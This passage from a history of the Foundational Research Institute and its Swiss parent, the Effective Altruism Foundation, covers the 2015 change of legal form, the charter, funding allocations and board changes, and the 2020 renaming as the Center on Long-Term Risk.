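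Both figures probably understate what the work cost. The associations recorded office setup costs under movement building and operations, and neither figure includes the value of unpaid work, which at FRI may have included the director's.

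## The Effective Altruism Foundation: how FRI gained a parent in 2015

EAF's charter dates from 24 July 2015, two years after FRI began, according to the Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*. Under Swiss law, a foundation becomes a legal person only when it is entered in the commercial register. EAF published its Basel register number but not the date of entry. The entry must have come after the charter and presumably came before November, when EAF took over GBS Schweiz's money.

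The wider movement heard about the change through the *EA Newsletter* of 12 October 2015, which reported that GBS Schweiz was "rebranding" as EAF and setting up a hub in Berlin. The same issue advertised a job establishing Sentience Politics in Germany. In November GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and funds to EAF. EACH dissolved on 15 December. GBS Schweiz seems not to have been dissolved, since EAF describes it only as inactive.

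The change was only partly a "rebranding", because the projects and most of the people carried on but a new legal entity of a different kind now held the money.

### What the members gave up

The members of a Swiss association elect its committee and can rewrite its statutes or vote to dissolve it. A foundation has no members. Its founder sets money aside for a stated purpose, a board manages the money, and a public authority checks that the board keeps to the purpose. A foundation's charter can be changed only under strict legal conditions, according to Startups.ch's *Changing the foundation charter* (2015), a post on a Swiss business blog.

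The fee-paying members of GBS Schweiz therefore had no vote in the body that succeeded it, but donors could be more confident that a future majority would not spend their money on something else. EAF answered to the federal supervisor of foundations in Bern, and its governing bodies were a board, a management team and an auditor. Board members served unpaid unless the foundation hired them for a separate job, according to EAF's information for Dutch donors. Staff pay was supposed to match pay for similar jobs elsewhere and cover a person's needs, without big differences between colleagues.

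The founder, whom the purpose clause does not name, reserved the right to change EAF's purpose under article 86a of the Swiss Civil Code. The law allows a founder to use this right only after ten years. EAF was already in liquidation by then, so the founder could never use it.

Nobody in the group seems to have published a reason for choosing a foundation. Tax is an unlikely reason, because donations to both associations were already tax-deductible. A wish for permanence is more plausible, but that is a guess.

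The group chose the new name "to coordinate the effective altruism (EA) community in the German-speaking area", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020). It gave this explanation more than four years later, when it dropped the brand, and did not mention Giordano Bruno. Still, the old name would have been awkward for that role, because it marked the group as the Swiss branch of a German secularist organisation and the group was planning an office in Berlin.

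There is no sign of a quarrel over the change. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung in Germany continued to take donations for the joint effective altruism project and handed it over completely only at the end of 2017, according to its *Effektiver Altruismus*. It said it would put any later donations towards its campaign for great ape rights.

### Where FRI fitted in the charter

The charter commits EAF to using scientific methods to improve "the quality of the lives of as many sentient beings as extensively ...". This goal has two quantities to maximise, the number of beings helped and the amount of help each receives, and no rule for choosing between them. The clause also makes EAF a think tank on effective ethical action and lists four fields of work: evidence-based poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and responsible approaches to future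 technologies. It commits the foundation to promoting effective altruism as well.

Among FRI's work, Tomasik's essays on AI came under future technologies, and his arguments for compromise between rival developers came under both future technologies and international cooperation. The think-tank sentence suited FRI even better in the original German, where the task is to work out the *Grundlagen* (foundations) of effective ethical action. "Foundational research" is a fair description of that task, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

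The clause does not mention the long-run future or give suffering general priority. It mentions suffering only in the item about animals. Elsewhere the aim is a better quality of life, which includes making a contented person happier as well as relieving a miserable one. A utilitarian who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could have signed the charter.

The foundation's leaders later described its aims more narrowly than the charter did. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation described its vision as "a world without extreme suffering" that offers all sentient beings a fulfilling life, and it gave special attention to s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The supervisor would have had little ground to object, because reducing suffering is one way of improving lives. But the leaders chose this priority, and different leaders could have used the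 same charter to focus on poverty.

The group also had a sister organization in New York with nearly the same purpose clause. There, the Effective Altruism Foundation made research on how to improve lives its "primary purpose" and its other purposes secondary. The accounts listed for the New York organization start in 2018, by which time research had become much more important to the group.

### What the parent paid for

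The Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's new parent, paid nothing towards the institute in 2015. It attributes 64,039 Swiss francs of FRI's costs that year to GBS Schweiz and 8,222 to EACH. The two associations also paid for all the group's other projects. They transferred 295,509 francs to the foundation, which spent 414,683 francs, all on grants to other charities. GBS Schweiz had handed over its activities in November, so one would expect the foundation to have paid at least some of the December salaries, but the associations may have kept paying the running costs until the end of the financial year.

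The relationship became financial in 2016. EAF received 877,918 Swiss francs in unrestricted donations, which it divided among its four projects. Donors earmarked another 372,375 francs for specific projects.

| Project | Share of untied donations | Donations earmarked by donors |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | 438,622 (50%) | 52,394 (14%) |
| Outreach | 279,592 (32%) | 50,672 (14%) |
| Sentience Politics | 90,630 (10%) | 134,687 (36%) |
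| Raising for Effective Giving | 69,073 (8%) | 134,621 (36%) |

FRI received half of the money that EAF could distribute at its own discretion, but only a seventh of the money that donors earmarked. The board considered the wishes of people who gave without conditions, as well as its own view of which projects were most effective and could use more money, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that it valued FRI much more than donors did. Some donors may have given without conditions because they knew and liked where the money would go.

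These figures are allocations, not spending. The Foundational Research Institute reported donations of 565,148 francs for 2016 and expenses of 245,154, so more than half of the money went into reserves. It still spent more than three times as much as in 2015. It spent 105,020 francs on salaries, 55,675 on travel and accommodation, and 33,002 on outside contractors. Rent was only 5,760 francs, presumably because the researchers shared EAF's offices or worked from home.

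The two sets of accounts agree almost to the franc on FRI's total income for the year, about 566,580 francs. However, about 74,000 francs that FRI counted as donations appear in EAF's summary as other income, a category that includes exchange-rate differences.

FRI's statement describes it as both a project of EAF and "a recognized club in Switzerland", where "club" is probably a translation of *Verein*. FRI may therefore have been a legal entity of its own, but EAF managed all of its finances, and the appendix to FRI's accounts describes EAF's charter, board and auditor.

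### Mannino leaves and Vollmer stays

Adriano Mannino was EAF's first known president. Lucius Caviola, who had written with him on the psychology of moral judgement, calls himself a co-founder and previous director of the foundation, which he describes as a "project incubator". Jonas Vollmer's term on the board also began in 2015.

Mannino resigned as president and left the board between autumn 2016, when a journalist still referred to him as president, and June 2017, when a list of the board no longer included him. The Effective Altruism Foundation gave three reasons in an undated notice: strategic differences between him and the management, his plan to focus on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he wanted to co-found. The foundation wrote warmly about him but did not explain the differences.

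Mannino's own account is missing, and his biography at the Parmenides Foundation mentions EAF only as the publisher of the 2015 policy paper on AI. The biography lends some support to the other two reasons, since he went on to take a doctorate in Munich, publish several short books of philosophy, and co-found a data company and a policy centre, though it does not date these ventures. The subject of the strategic dispute is unclear. In 2017 EAF spun off Sentience Politics, of which Mannino had been president, but nobody has publicly connected the spin-off to the dispute.

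After he left, the parent's board was closer to FRI's subject and included several people who worked on its questions. Lukas Gloor, who had written the institute's case for suffering-focused ethics, was president by June 2017, with Vollmer as vice-president. Three of the eight members, Gloor, David Althaus and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had co-written the AI paper with Mannino. Two newcomers, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann, published research for the group the following year on how AI systems might cooperate or deflect threats.

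Vollmer moved further into management. In 2018 the foundation named Stefan Torges co-executive director alongside him, and Vollmer was also vice-president of the New York body. In March 2020 he wrote the announcement that renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk. By 20 August he was writing for EA Funds, a grant-making project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, in *The EA meta fund is now the EA infrastructure fund* (Vollmer, 2020). He later said that he had run the Center on Long-Term Risk. If he had changed jobs by that August, he ran it under that name for only a few months, and he was probably counting his earlier years at EAF and FRI.

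### The project replaces its parent

For 2018, EAF still budgeted for its projects separately. FRI was to receive 318,188 francs, a third of the total, and already had 16 months of reserves. It shared an operations team with the community building and fundraising projects. Donors could still earmark gifts for FRI, but EAF warned that this would not always make a difference, because staff worked in the same office and discussed strategy together. If an earmarked gift covers a cost that EAF would have paid anyway, it frees other money for something else.

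A year later, donors could no longer choose between projects, apart from possible exceptions for large gifts, according to Torges and Vollmer in *Our plans for 2019*. The Center on Long-Term Risk accordingly lists its finances from 2018 onwards as part of "EAF core". Torges and Vollmer wanted to concentrate on research into s-risks from advanced AI and on grants for people doing similar work, and they were handing most of the community building over to other groups. They also admitted that they had changed strategy too slowly. About 80 percent of the funding came from a very small number of donors.

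Once the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had taken up FRI's subject, it had little use for two names. In its plans for 2020, EAF announced that it would look for a name that suited the new strategy. On 6 March 2020, FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the group stopped using the EAF brand. Vollmer (2020) wrote in *EAF/FRI are now the center on long-term risk (CLR)* that the renamed project would carry out most of the group's activities.

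Some of the other reasons for changing the name came from the group's move to London the previous year. "Institute" is a protected term in Britain, and EAF was easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff also found the name FRI "confusing and grandiose" for a small team that made grants and gave career advice as well as doing research. They collected more than 600 ideas for a replacement. The Center on Long-Term Risk explained that they left the word "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. They put it in the tagline and mission statement instead.

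The legal entities kept the name EAF to save effort. The Swiss foundation's charter therefore still required it to promote effective altruism, although the foundation had given up most of its community building and no longer used EAF as a brand.

At the end of 2021 the Center moved its operations to an independent charity registered in England and Wales, with its own constitution and trustees. Supporting that charity was EAF's largest programme in 2022. Althaus was EAF's last president. EAF says it has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, while the Center says EAF's operations ended in 2025. Both dates can be right, because a body in liquidation still has to settle its affairs. The German arm in Berlin, which was also called a *Stiftung* but was legally an association, is no longer active either.
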